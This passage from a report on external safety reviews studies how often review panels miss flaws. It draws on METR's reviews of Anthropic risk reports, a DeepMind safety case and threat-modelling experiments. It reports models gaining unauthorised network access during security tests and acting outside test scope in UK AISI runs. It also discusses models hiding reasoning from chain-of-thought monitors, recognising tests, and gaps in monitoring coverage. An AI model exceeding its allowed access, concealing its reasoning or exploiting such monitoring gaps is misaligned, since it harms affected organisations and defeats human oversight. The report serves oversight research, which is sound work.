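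Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the first of these arguments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy. They concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. A small team worked on the review for nearly ten weeks, with access to the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and some internal test data.

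METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment depended on. Some concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out while still acting on it.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't explain why the first answer was wrong. Reading the report more carefully would probably not have exposed the mistake, which was found because METR asked a specific question and someone at Anthropic was willing to check the answer.

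METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them. An employee who has read the official answer may simply repeat it. But METR had completed only one such interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The next review was quicker. Anthropic shared a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR updated its review the next day. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. The DeepMind review's bibliography lists five authors for METR's review, so the team was about the size of the panels considered here.

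In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but with more reservations. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal a misaligned model, partly because the model might recognise that it was in a test. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of sixteen employees

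In May 2026, METR accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that a model could automate research, including AI research. METR conducted the review from early March to late April.

Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or zero.

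Five of the 16 employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR had already commented on the same survey in its March review. It complained that the follow-up might have put pressure on people, but it also wrote that all five changed their answers to negative ones. METR therefore missed the error once, though it could hardly have found it in March without more information about the follow-up. This is a rare documented miss by an outside reviewer, but it concerns evidence rather than the design of a deployment.

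METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research.

### More access and less access

The reviews of autumn 2026 differed greatly in how much METR could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

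METR reviewed another part of the same report, with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Greater access made the results harder for outsiders to check. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached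 different conclusions.

### What the developer changed

Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's comments, and METR then removed some of the issues it had raised. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. The counts for the first three reviews are:

| Review | Significant issues, first version | Significant issues, final version | Minor issues, first version | Minor issues, final version |
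|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

(For March and May, the first-version counts add the issues METR removed to those that remained. For May, METR removed issues because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.)

The final versions therefore understate how much METR found. METR (2026) published both versions of its March review and recommends the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. METR did the same in May.

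The removed issues mostly called for clearer claims or better reasoning, so Anthropic could resolve them by rewriting the report. Rewriting improves the argument but doesn't by itself make the system safer. There are also some signs of changes in practice. In the October 2025 review, METR welcomed Anthropic's plans to reduce training pressure on the reasoning of future models.

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues mentioned no changes other than minor edits to their own review after feedback from Anthropic. These edits did not change their conclusions.

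### Design findings and argument findings

Most findings in all of these reviews concern the argument or the evidence:

| Review | Examples about the argument or evidence | Examples about the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety case, April 2026 | "Severe harm" undefined; nine of 11 tests much alike | Oversight layers might fail together |
| METR, October 2025 | Tests might not reveal hidden goals | Unclear how hard it would be to sabotage safety research, given the precautions in place |
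| METR, March 2026 | The model might recognise tests | Monitoring covered only a tenth of the activity in a coding tool |
| METR, May 2026 | The survey couldn't separate a low risk from a moderate one | None |
| METR, October 2026 | The case for low risk depended on limited abilities | Monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested |

The finding about monitoring coverage is the closest to an ordinary design-level flaw. METR advised Anthropic to raise the coverage of its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. Suppose that Anthropic had chosen the sessions to monitor at random. It would then have had a 10% chance of covering a problem that occurred in one session. For a problem that occurred in ten sessions, the chance of covering it at least once would have been

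1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Sampling is therefore reasonable for common problems but poor for rare ones, and a single rare action could be the one that matters.

METR also advised that when Anthropic uses a language model for an important check, such as scanning training tasks for bad incentives, it should use several different models and have people verify the results. A single model may miss the same kind of problem every time. Review panels should include reviewers with different methods for the same reason.

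Reviewers can find more flaws of this kind if developers describe their deployments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed in the autumn, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, which covers automated monitoring, the isolation of models during training and testing, and the review of code changes. That is much more information than DeepMind's reviewers had. But the appendix is the company's own summary, and it may leave out a setting like the one-minute rule because the company sees nothing wrong with it.

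### Why none of the reviews gives a recall figure

Measuring recall requires a complete list of flaws, and nobody had one for DeepMind's argument or Anthropic's safeguards. The 20 defeaters could be nearly all of the flaws or a small share of them.

The overlap between DeepMind's list of defeaters and its reviewers' list is a poor basis for estimating the total. The lists had 10 defeaters in common, much as Ana and Ben had 6 flaws in common, but the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before they wrote their own, so the overlap mostly shows which of DeepMind's concerns they accepted. METR likewise had a draft of Anthropic's internal review during its first two reviews. The DeepMind team's six initial lists would have been suitable for an estimate, but the paper doesn't include them separately.

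Precision is also uncertain, because when METR removed an issue, Anthropic might have fixed a real weakness or supplied information showing that there had never been one. In March, for instance, METR dropped a concern about missing evidence after Anthropic explained privately what its tests had shown.

Repeated agreement that the risk is low doesn't solve the problem, because the same organisation wrote all the reviews of Anthropic and some of the same people worked on more than one. Anthropic could also veto publication of the March, May and October 2026 reviews. A developer with a veto could block the most critical reviews, which would make the published ones more favourable overall than the full set. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and it let METR announce that the March and May reviews were under way, so people might have noticed if either had never appeared.

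In a test similar to seeding, Anthropic checked whether its own auditors could discover the problem in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They did, but METR found this unsurprising because the misbehaviour was common and easy to trigger. In METR's view, the result gave little evidence of whether the auditors would catch a subtle or rare problem. Testing reviewers with planted design flaws has the same weakness.

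### Incidents as evidence of missed flaws

A serious incident in a system that a panel had reviewed could reveal a flaw the panel missed. That would show that the panel's recall was below 100%, but it wouldn't give a recall figure. Two sets of incidents from 2026 come close to this, but neither clearly involves a design that an outside panel had approved.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. By this report's definition, the misconfiguration was an error in carrying out the design, not a flaw in the design. A reviewer with a diagram of the test would have seen no internet connection, but could still have asked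 whether the test included a check that the isolation worked.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The search left out a set of records that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained the fourth case. The first search had therefore found at most three quarters of the incidents. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four cases and no others as serious.

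The fourth case, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, also weakens one of the reasons METR gave in March for trusting that model, that the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. That statement could still be true, because this incident occurred during testing. But the incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none has happened. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents to support this kind of argument.

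Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the other set of incidents, which occurred in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In 9 of 43 test runs (21%), the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, as it usually did for such tests at the time, and has since ended the practice. This looks more like a design-level flaw, but it was in the institute's test, not in the internal deployments that METR had been reviewing.

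Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed another problem that is closer to METR's subject. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. METR's March review had called for wider monitoring but hadn't identified this case. METR missed the agents only if they were already running in March, and Anthropic may have set them up later.

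## How far do the inspection results apply to AI review panels?

Like the inspectors in the experiments, a panel that reads about an AI deployment will probably miss a good share of its flaws, and its members won't know how many. The percentages from the experiments may not apply to panels, because panels differ from the inspectors in some ways that raise recall and others that lower it, and nobody has measured how large most of these effects are.

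### Size, expertise and familiarity

Most of the teams in the experiments were about as small as an AI review panel. The STRIDE teams had about four members each, while six people reviewed DeepMind's safety case and five wrote METR's review of March 2026. The STRIDE teams' average recall of 31% to 62% is therefore already for a group about the size of a panel. A panel is smaller than the nine railway teams combined, which had 27 people. The 50% from the 19-flaw experiment is for one person reading alone, and a panel that pools separate lists should do better than its average member. Pooling also combines everyone's false reports, so precision falls unless the panel checks each item.

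Greater expertise should raise both recall and precision, because security professionals would avoid some of the students' mistakes. The size of the gain in recall is less certain, because the clearest gap between professionals and students was in reading code, and years in industry had no significant effect in the Microsoft experiment.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In *Automating the Early Detection of Security Design Flaws* (Tuma, Sion and colleagues, 2020), two security experts searched 26 data-flow diagrams for five kinds of flaw. They practised on four diagrams and agreed on common criteria before dividing up the rest, but still marked five diagrams as needing a second opinion. They disagreed on 33% of the flaws reported in those five. The overall rate was presumably lower, because these were the hardest diagrams, but a panel reviewing a frontier system is likely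 to get hard cases too.

Like an AI review panel, the students were new to the systems they reviewed, but each of their systems fitted into 30 or 50 pages. A frontier developer's internal deployment may involve many teams and tools, and a panel could spend weeks on it and still understand it less completely than the students understood theirs after an afternoon. The Vienna students did better on a second part of the same system, which suggests that unfamiliarity lowers recall, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Unfamiliarity probably lowers precision too, because misunderstandings lead to false reports.

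### Missing and redacted documents

Even the documents in the experiments had gaps. In the 19-flaw experiment, inspectors complained of missing information in a quarter of the cases where there was a flaw. Yet Tuma and colleagues noted that none of the inspectors' 11 false reports came with such a complaint. This is partly because the scoring rule required inspectors to report a flaw whenever the document lacked the information to rule one out.

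The same rule would work badly on a redacted document. A reviewer would have to report a flaw for every redacted paragraph, and many of those reports would be false, because the developer may have removed the description of a working safeguard. If the reviewer instead assumed that the hidden safeguards work, she would miss the ones that don't. It seems better to record each gap as a question for the developer. That protects precision, but an unanswered question doesn't count as a flaw found.

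Gaps also put a ceiling on recall. Suppose the documents describe the parts of a deployment that contain 60% of its flaws, and the panel finds half of the flaws in those parts:

recall for the whole deployment = 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

Judging by what it could see, the panel might reasonably think it had found half.

A diagram can leave out parts of a system even when no one has redacted it. For the automation study, 13 researchers drew the 26 diagrams from one-page descriptions of four systems. Their drawings of one messaging app ranged from 17 elements to 56. Some of the difference is style, but the smaller drawing must omit or merge parts that the larger one shows, and a reviewer can't point to a flaw in a part that isn't shown. Missing information has the most predictable effect on recall of all the differences between panels and experiments, although the size of that effect depends on what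 is missing.

### Trying the catalogue on the payment agent

Inspectors in the 19-flaw experiment looked only for the kinds of flaw in their catalogue. To see how well that catalogue suits an AI system, we can turn each entry into a question about the invented company's payment agent:

| Flaw type | Question for the payment agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | Must a clerk log in before instructing the agent? | Direct |
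| Authentication bypass | Can a supplier's email reach the agent as if it were a clerk's instruction? | Needs rewording |
| Relying on single-factor authentication | Is a password enough to approve a payment? | Direct |
| Insufficient session management | Does the agent's memory of one clerk's task carry over into another's? | Needs rewording |
| Downgrade authentication | Can the approver use an older, weaker login? | Direct |
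| Insufficient cryptographic key management | Does someone replace and destroy old encryption keys? | Direct |
| Missing authorisation | Does anything check that this clerk may order payments? | Direct |
| Missing access control | Can any employee open the supplier database? | Direct |
| No re-authentication | Must the approver log in again for a large payment? | Direct |
| Unmonitored execution | Can a clerk flood the approval service with requests? | Direct |
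| No context when authorising | Does the gateway know whose instruction the agent is following? | Needs rewording |
| Not revoking authorisation | Does a clerk lose access on leaving the company? | Direct |
| Insecure data storage | Are bank details encrypted in the database? | Direct |
| Insufficient credentials management | Do all clerks and agents share one payment key? | Direct |
| Insecure data exposure | Do payment requests travel over encrypted connections? | Direct |
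| Custom or weak encryption | Does the company use a current, standard method? | Direct |
| Not validating input | Does anything check what an invoice tells the agent to do, as well as its format? | Needs rewording |
| Insufficient auditing | Does the log record emails? | Direct |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | Can the agent call its tools in an endless loop? | Needs rewording |

By this count, 14 of the 19 types apply directly and five need rewording, though someone else might sort a few differently. Most of the rewording is needed because an AI agent can treat text as an instruction. In ordinary software, an invoice with the right fields in the right format is harmless. An agent might read a line on the invoice such as "use this new bank account" and obey it. The catalogue's entry on validating input comes closest to this problem, and it is the one that Tuma and colleagues proposed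 to drop.

Two of the three flaws in the payment agent's design, the shared key and the unlogged emails, exactly match entries in the catalogue. The third, the one-minute rule, has no exact match. An inspector might report it as missing authorisation, but that entry covers systems with no authorisation mechanism, and this system has one that times out after a minute. The catalogue therefore omits a common flaw that has nothing to do with AI.

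Experts evidently notice some flaws outside the list they are using. In *Automatic security-flaw detection*, Berger and Plump (2025) re-examined the two experts' findings from the 26 diagrams. Of 367 entries, 62 (17%) belonged to none of the five kinds of flaw the experts were looking for, though some may belong to the catalogue's other 14 types. The experts' recall for unlisted flaws is unknown.

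Newer catalogues cover problems that the 19 types would not capture even if reworded. *owasp llm top 10 2026*, the security firm Citadelo's guide to OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, recommends separating generation from execution and verifying claims before acting on them. At the invented company, the agent might wrongly conclude that an invoice is unpaid and pay it again, even though everyone involved had the right permissions and the log was complete. The design flaw is that nothing checks the agent's conclusion against the payment records.

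Disclosure of sensitive information ranks second on OWASP's list of risks. Citadelo explains that its severity now depends on what a recipient can learn from the text, whether or not it looks like ordinary language. So a filter that blocks account numbers would not be enough if the agent could describe a supplier's finances in its own words.

These lists are still changing. Improper output handling, or passing a model's output to other software without proper checks, fell from fifth place to tenth. Citadelo also describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry near the top where OWASP's vote and its incident data fully agree. If the vote and the incident data support different priorities for the other top entries, a panel shouldn't use the ranking as its reading order.

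Reviewers can adapt existing methods to some extent. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, keeps STRIDE's six categories but reinterprets each of them. It also shows why reviewers can't simply copy a threat's severity from a catalogue. For example, an attack that makes a model waste tokens, the units of text it processes, gets a higher severity score in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges.

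An outdated or general catalogue will therefore lower recall for AI-specific flaws. It may hardly change precision, because the questions that do apply are still clear.

### What the diagram doesn't determine

In the home monitoring system, the gateway passes on a smoke reading because a programmer wrote a rule for it, but no such rule determines which request the payment agent will send to the tool gateway. The agent's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and whatever it has just read. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, a report on a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes such behaviour as difficult to predict and existing methods of analysis as insufficient.

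A panel can avoid part of this problem by treating the agent as an untrusted user who might send any request the gateway accepts, and then checking what the rest of the system would allow. Under this assumption, the one-minute rule is a flaw however well the model behaves. This makes the task much like ordinary threat analysis, and it is probably the best way to apply the inspection results to an AI system.

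The first of its two drawbacks is a longer list of reports, many of them about things the model would never do. In the STRIDE experiments, the researchers could reject a threat if no realistic attack led to it. With a learned model, the developer and the panel may disagree about what is realistic, and neither can settle the matter from the diagram. Precision is then both lower and hard to measure.

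The other drawback of assuming the worst about a model is that some safety arguments depend on its behaviour. DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, and a panel that assumed the worst would ignore that argument instead of reviewing it. To review such an argument, a panel has to examine test results, and software inspection studies provide little evidence about how well people do that.

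### Checklists for safety cases

A panel reviewing a safety case needs questions about the argument as well as the system's design. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist of 19 defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, written mainly for developers who argue that a model can't help with cyberattacks. The defeaters fall into four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness, and cognitive biases.

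Some of the questions are specific enough to be useful. One is whether the developer has defined the key terms and used them consistently, which would have exposed the undefined "severe harm" in DeepMind's argument. Another is about interactions between the AI system and the infrastructure around it, which could lead a reviewer to the approval service at the invented company. Others, such as whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, are so broad that almost anyone could answer yes to them.

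Barrett and colleagues don't expect developers to find every defeater themselves, because people who build a safety case want it to succeed. They recommend three rounds of attacks on the argument, first by the team itself, then by colleagues outside the team, and finally by outsiders. The team revises the argument after each round. In support, they cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it because they had a different mindset and weren't strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. This shows what outsiders can contribute, but one success doesn't show how many problems the same reviewers missed.

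Missing a single defeater can matter more than missing a single flaw in a list. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

0.993⁷ ≈ 95%

A panel could find most of the defeaters in a safety case and still miss the one that undermines its conclusion. The panel would then have high recall even though the safety case was unsound.

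### Programs that search diagrams

Nearly all the inspectors in the experiments worked without software help, but a panel today can use as much as it likes. The older kind of help is a program that applies fixed rules to a diagram. Tuma, Sion and colleagues wrote one for five of the 19 flaw types. To find insecure data exposure, for instance, the program reports every arrow that carries unencrypted sensitive data without a secure channel to protect it.

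The researchers compared the program's findings with those of the two experts and reported 53% precision and 76% recall. Recall was 93% for key management flaws but only 32% for insufficient auditing, partly because the rules for auditing and data storage overlap. Experts who noticed a database without logging usually filed it under storage, while the program filed it under auditing, and the mismatch counted as both a false report and a miss.

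The headline figures were too high. Berger and Plump found that the calculation had counted some matches twice, once from the program's list and once from the experts'. That is how the program could get 334 correct findings when the experts' list had only 305 entries of the five types. With each match counted once, the program did worse:

| Who searched | What they searched | Precision | Recall |
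|---|---|---|---|
| Program by Tuma and colleagues, as published | 26 diagrams, five flaw types | 53% | 76% |
| The same program, recounted | 26 diagrams, five flaw types | 33% | 64% |
| Program by Berger and colleagues, recounted | 26 diagrams, five flaw types | 42% | 67% |
| Six inspectors with the catalogue | Home monitoring system, 19 flaw types | 93% | 50% |
| Ten STRIDE teams | Publishing platform, threats | 81% | 36% |

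Berger helped develop the competing program in the third row, so he had an interest in the comparison's outcome. But Berger and Plump tried five ways of counting, and the first program's precision never rose above 42%. Its recall ranged from 59% to 72%.

In the table, programs seem to find more flaws than people but make many more false reports. That is plausible, since a program checks every arrow the same way. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the programs looked for only five kinds of flaw, in diagrams where someone had already labelled the sensitive data and the protections. Their recall is also measured against the flaws two experts found, so a program isn't penalised for missing flaws that the experts also missed.

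The experts' list is also open to question. Berger's program reported 48 cases in which a diagram showed no plan for creating, replacing or destroying a key, while the experts reported four. Both used the same written guideline, so either the experts overlooked dozens of flaws or the program applied the guideline too literally.

For two of the five flaw types, key management and data storage, the two programs missed exactly the same flaws. Berger and Plump suggest that the diagrams may have lacked the information needed to find them. If so, more programs wouldn't help a panel that has only the diagram.

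A panel could still use such a program to produce an initial list of possible flaws. On the recounted figures, the first program made about 15 reports per diagram, of which five were correct. An expert could sort through 15 reports quickly, and might well find flaws she would have missed. But she should read the design herself before seeing the list, because the list may influence where she looks.

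### Reviewing with a language model

A language model can read ordinary documents, so it doesn't need a labelled diagram. The hope is that it will notice what people miss. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this argument with an example in which a researcher identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant identifies 70%. If they miss hazards independently, both will miss

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

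The same calculation was too optimistic for panels of people, and it has the same weakness here. The pair would still miss 20% of hazards if the assistant caught only those the researcher had already found, and would miss none if it caught everything the researcher overlooked. The 80% and 70% figures are also illustrative, so the example shows only what assistance could achieve.

The important question is therefore how much the misses overlap, and the available evidence on this is only indirect. In *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design* (2026), 18 pairs of software professionals had 90 minutes to design a system with access to a language model. Some designs gained novel and valuable features, but the model's creative suggestions were relatively homogeneous. If models' suggestions are equally homogeneous when they look for flaws, reviewers who consult the same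 model may list similar flaws. However, the pairs in this study were designing a system, and reviewing one may be different.

Agreement between copies of a model does not show that they are reliable. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing a different expert, how likely it was that eight known defeaters were true. Over ten repetitions, the panel's estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore reproducible, but all 50 copies had learned from the same training data, so they could easily miss the same problems.

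*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gives an example of several models missing the same threats. The models sorted threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. Nearly all classed eavesdropping on one connection as information disclosure but left out spoofing and tampering, which it could lead to. The equivalent for the payment agent would be noticing that an outsider could read the payment key in transit but not that he could then use it. The models tested are now old, and current ones may well do better.

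Only *threat modeling with llms*, a blog post about unpublished research, gives figures for both missed threats and false reports. A system that combined a language model with human verification found 86% of general threats to machine-learning systems, with a precision of 46%. An existing tool, StrideGPT, found 43%, with a precision of 14%.

These percentages probably rest on very few threats. The post's recall figures for general threats are all multiples of one seventh, so that list most likely had seven entries, of which the system found six. A 95% interval for six out of seven runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. The post also compares software only with software, so it doesn't show how many threats the same people would have found on their own.

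False reports are a practical problem even if recall improves. Shostack + Friends' *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* describes a course in which a student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some students received more than 50 pages of output, which nobody wanted to review. Asking for concise lists helped some students, though a shorter list isn't necessarily more accurate.

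People may also accept bad advice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) studied people who used a language model for security tasks such as detecting phishing. Those who lacked confidence in their own knowledge tended to accept the model's suggestions. Experts on a panel should be less prone to this in their own field, but they will be less sure of themselves in other members' fields. For example, an AI researcher might not question the model's assessment of how the payment system handles keys.

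None of these studies measured both the flaws people missed and the flaws they falsely reported when reviewing the same design with and without a language model. The closest is a planned experiment, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024). Participants would judge whether suggested threats are real, with or without a diagram and with or without a model's advice, so the experiment would not measure how many threats people find. The researchers expect more false positives if people trust the advice. They had run a pilot with 41 students and planned to collect the final data from practitioners.

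Research on AI systems has had the same gap. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes a way to analyse threats to applications that contain language models. The work began with a trial of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers were still deciding how to measure success.

Language models have improved a lot since most of these studies, so the results don't show that current models can't help. A panel that uses a current model would probably find somewhat more flaws. It could test this by having members read the design and hand in their lists of flaws before they see what the model adds.

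### Reviews in industry

Laboratory inspectors usually had a set method and a single, up-to-date description of the system, even if it had gaps. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023) found much looser conditions in industry. For *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* ("threat modeling" is another name for threat analysis), they interviewed 13 people from seven large organisations in fields such as finance, transport and energy between August 2022 and February 2023.

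Most of the organisations used STRIDE, but few followed it step by step. Developers and the product's owner met with a facilitator from the security team, ideally for about two hours, because people lost interest in longer sessions. They usually stopped when nobody had anything new to say or when they had covered every part of the diagram. Several interviewees thought holding the session mattered more than doing it well, since it also taught developers to think about security.

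Documentation was a constant problem. One interviewee said that what the team received was "almost never up-to-date", so sessions often began with redrawing the diagram. Someone would then mention a component that others on the same team hadn't known about. If the people who build a system don't know all of it, a panel can't assume that the developer's description is complete. An outdated document worsens both measures, because reviewers report flaws that the engineers have already fixed and miss newer ones.

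Nobody knew how well the sessions worked. One interviewee called the value of threat modeling "an article of faith". Another suggested checking whether penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into the system, found anything the session had missed. The same check would be sensible for an AI panel, although penetration tests also miss flaws.

The interviews have limits as evidence. The Dutch cybersecurity agency that paid for the study supplied the contacts, and the researchers looked for people directly involved in threat modeling, who probably think well of threat modeling. Sion and colleagues also warn that their sample is too small for percentages to be meaningful.

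In some respects, an AI review panel is more like the laboratory teams than these organisations. All seven organisations did their threat modeling in-house, whereas a panel comes from outside and works mostly from documents. Panels also have far more time. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, or over 600 hours, compared with 25 hours for an average STRIDE team. More time should raise recall, but none of the experiments measured by how much.

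The nearest match in the Dutch study is software that an organisation buys from someone else. Its reviewers depend on the seller for information, and interviewees said sellers differed in how much they could provide. One organisation's review before a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack, according to those involved. A buyer who reviews early can still demand changes, while teams that reviewed finished systems sometimes found problems that were practically impossible to fix.

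### The differences together

| How a panel differs | Likely effect on recall | Likely effect on precision | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few reviewers pool their lists | Higher than for one inspector, lower than for many teams | Lower, unless the panel checks each report | Fairly sure of the direction |
| More expertise | Higher | Higher | Fairly sure for precision, less so for recall |
| Less complete knowledge of a large system | Lower | Lower | Moderately sure |
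| Missing, outdated or redacted documents | Lower | Depends on how the panel treats gaps | Very sure for recall |
| Flaws that no catalogue lists | Lower | Little change | Fairly sure for recall |
| A learned model | Lower for flaws that depend on its behaviour | Lower, and harder to judge | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Rule-based programs | Higher for the flaws they cover | Lower before an expert checks the list | Moderately sure |
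| Language models | Probably higher | Probably lower without careful checking | Unsure |
| Much more time | Probably higher | Unknown | Unsure |

The rows can't simply be added up, because the factors in them affect each other. For instance, expertise helps more when documents are incomplete, because an expert knows what should be there. A language model may help readers who are unfamiliar with the material more than those who know it, but the unfamiliar readers will also be less able to spot the model's mistakes.

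### The case for and against applying the results

The best argument for applying the results is that the task and the people are much the same. A reviewer of an AI deployment reads a description, imagines how the parts will behave, and tries to notice what is missing. People have found this hard with requirements, designs and code, in universities and in companies, and with every reading technique that researchers have tried. A missing log entry is no easier to notice in an AI system than in other software. The 14 catalogue entries that fit the payment agent also suggest that much of what can go wrong is ordinary. Even METR's specialist reviewers overlooked a problem with Anthropic's employee survey the first time.

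Panels may be too expert and careful for the student results on precision to apply to them. Expertise is a weaker reason to dismiss the results on recall, because even the professionals in the Java experiment missed most of the defects.

The best argument against applying the inspection results to AI review panels is that the figures don't carry over from one experiment to the next. Average precision for the same home monitoring system ranged from 40% to 93%, depending on the method and the scoring. Recall depends just as heavily on how the experimenters count flaws. So it makes little sense to apply a figure from a student exercise to experts who have several months, can question the developer, and are reviewing a system whose behaviour no diagram determines.

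Because of this objection, we can't give a panel a recall figure. Suppose 90% of all flaws can be found from the documents an expert panel is given, and the panel finds 80% of those. Its recall is 72%. If only 40% can be found from the documents and the panel finds 50% of those, its recall is 20%. We can't tell from the experiments which figure is closer to the truth for a given panel.

The more modest claim that panels miss flaws doesn't depend on a particular percentage. Rejecting it would require a reason to think that expertise and time make up for nearly everything reviewers overlook or can't see. None of the evidence from professionals suggests that they do, and redacted documents make it less likely.
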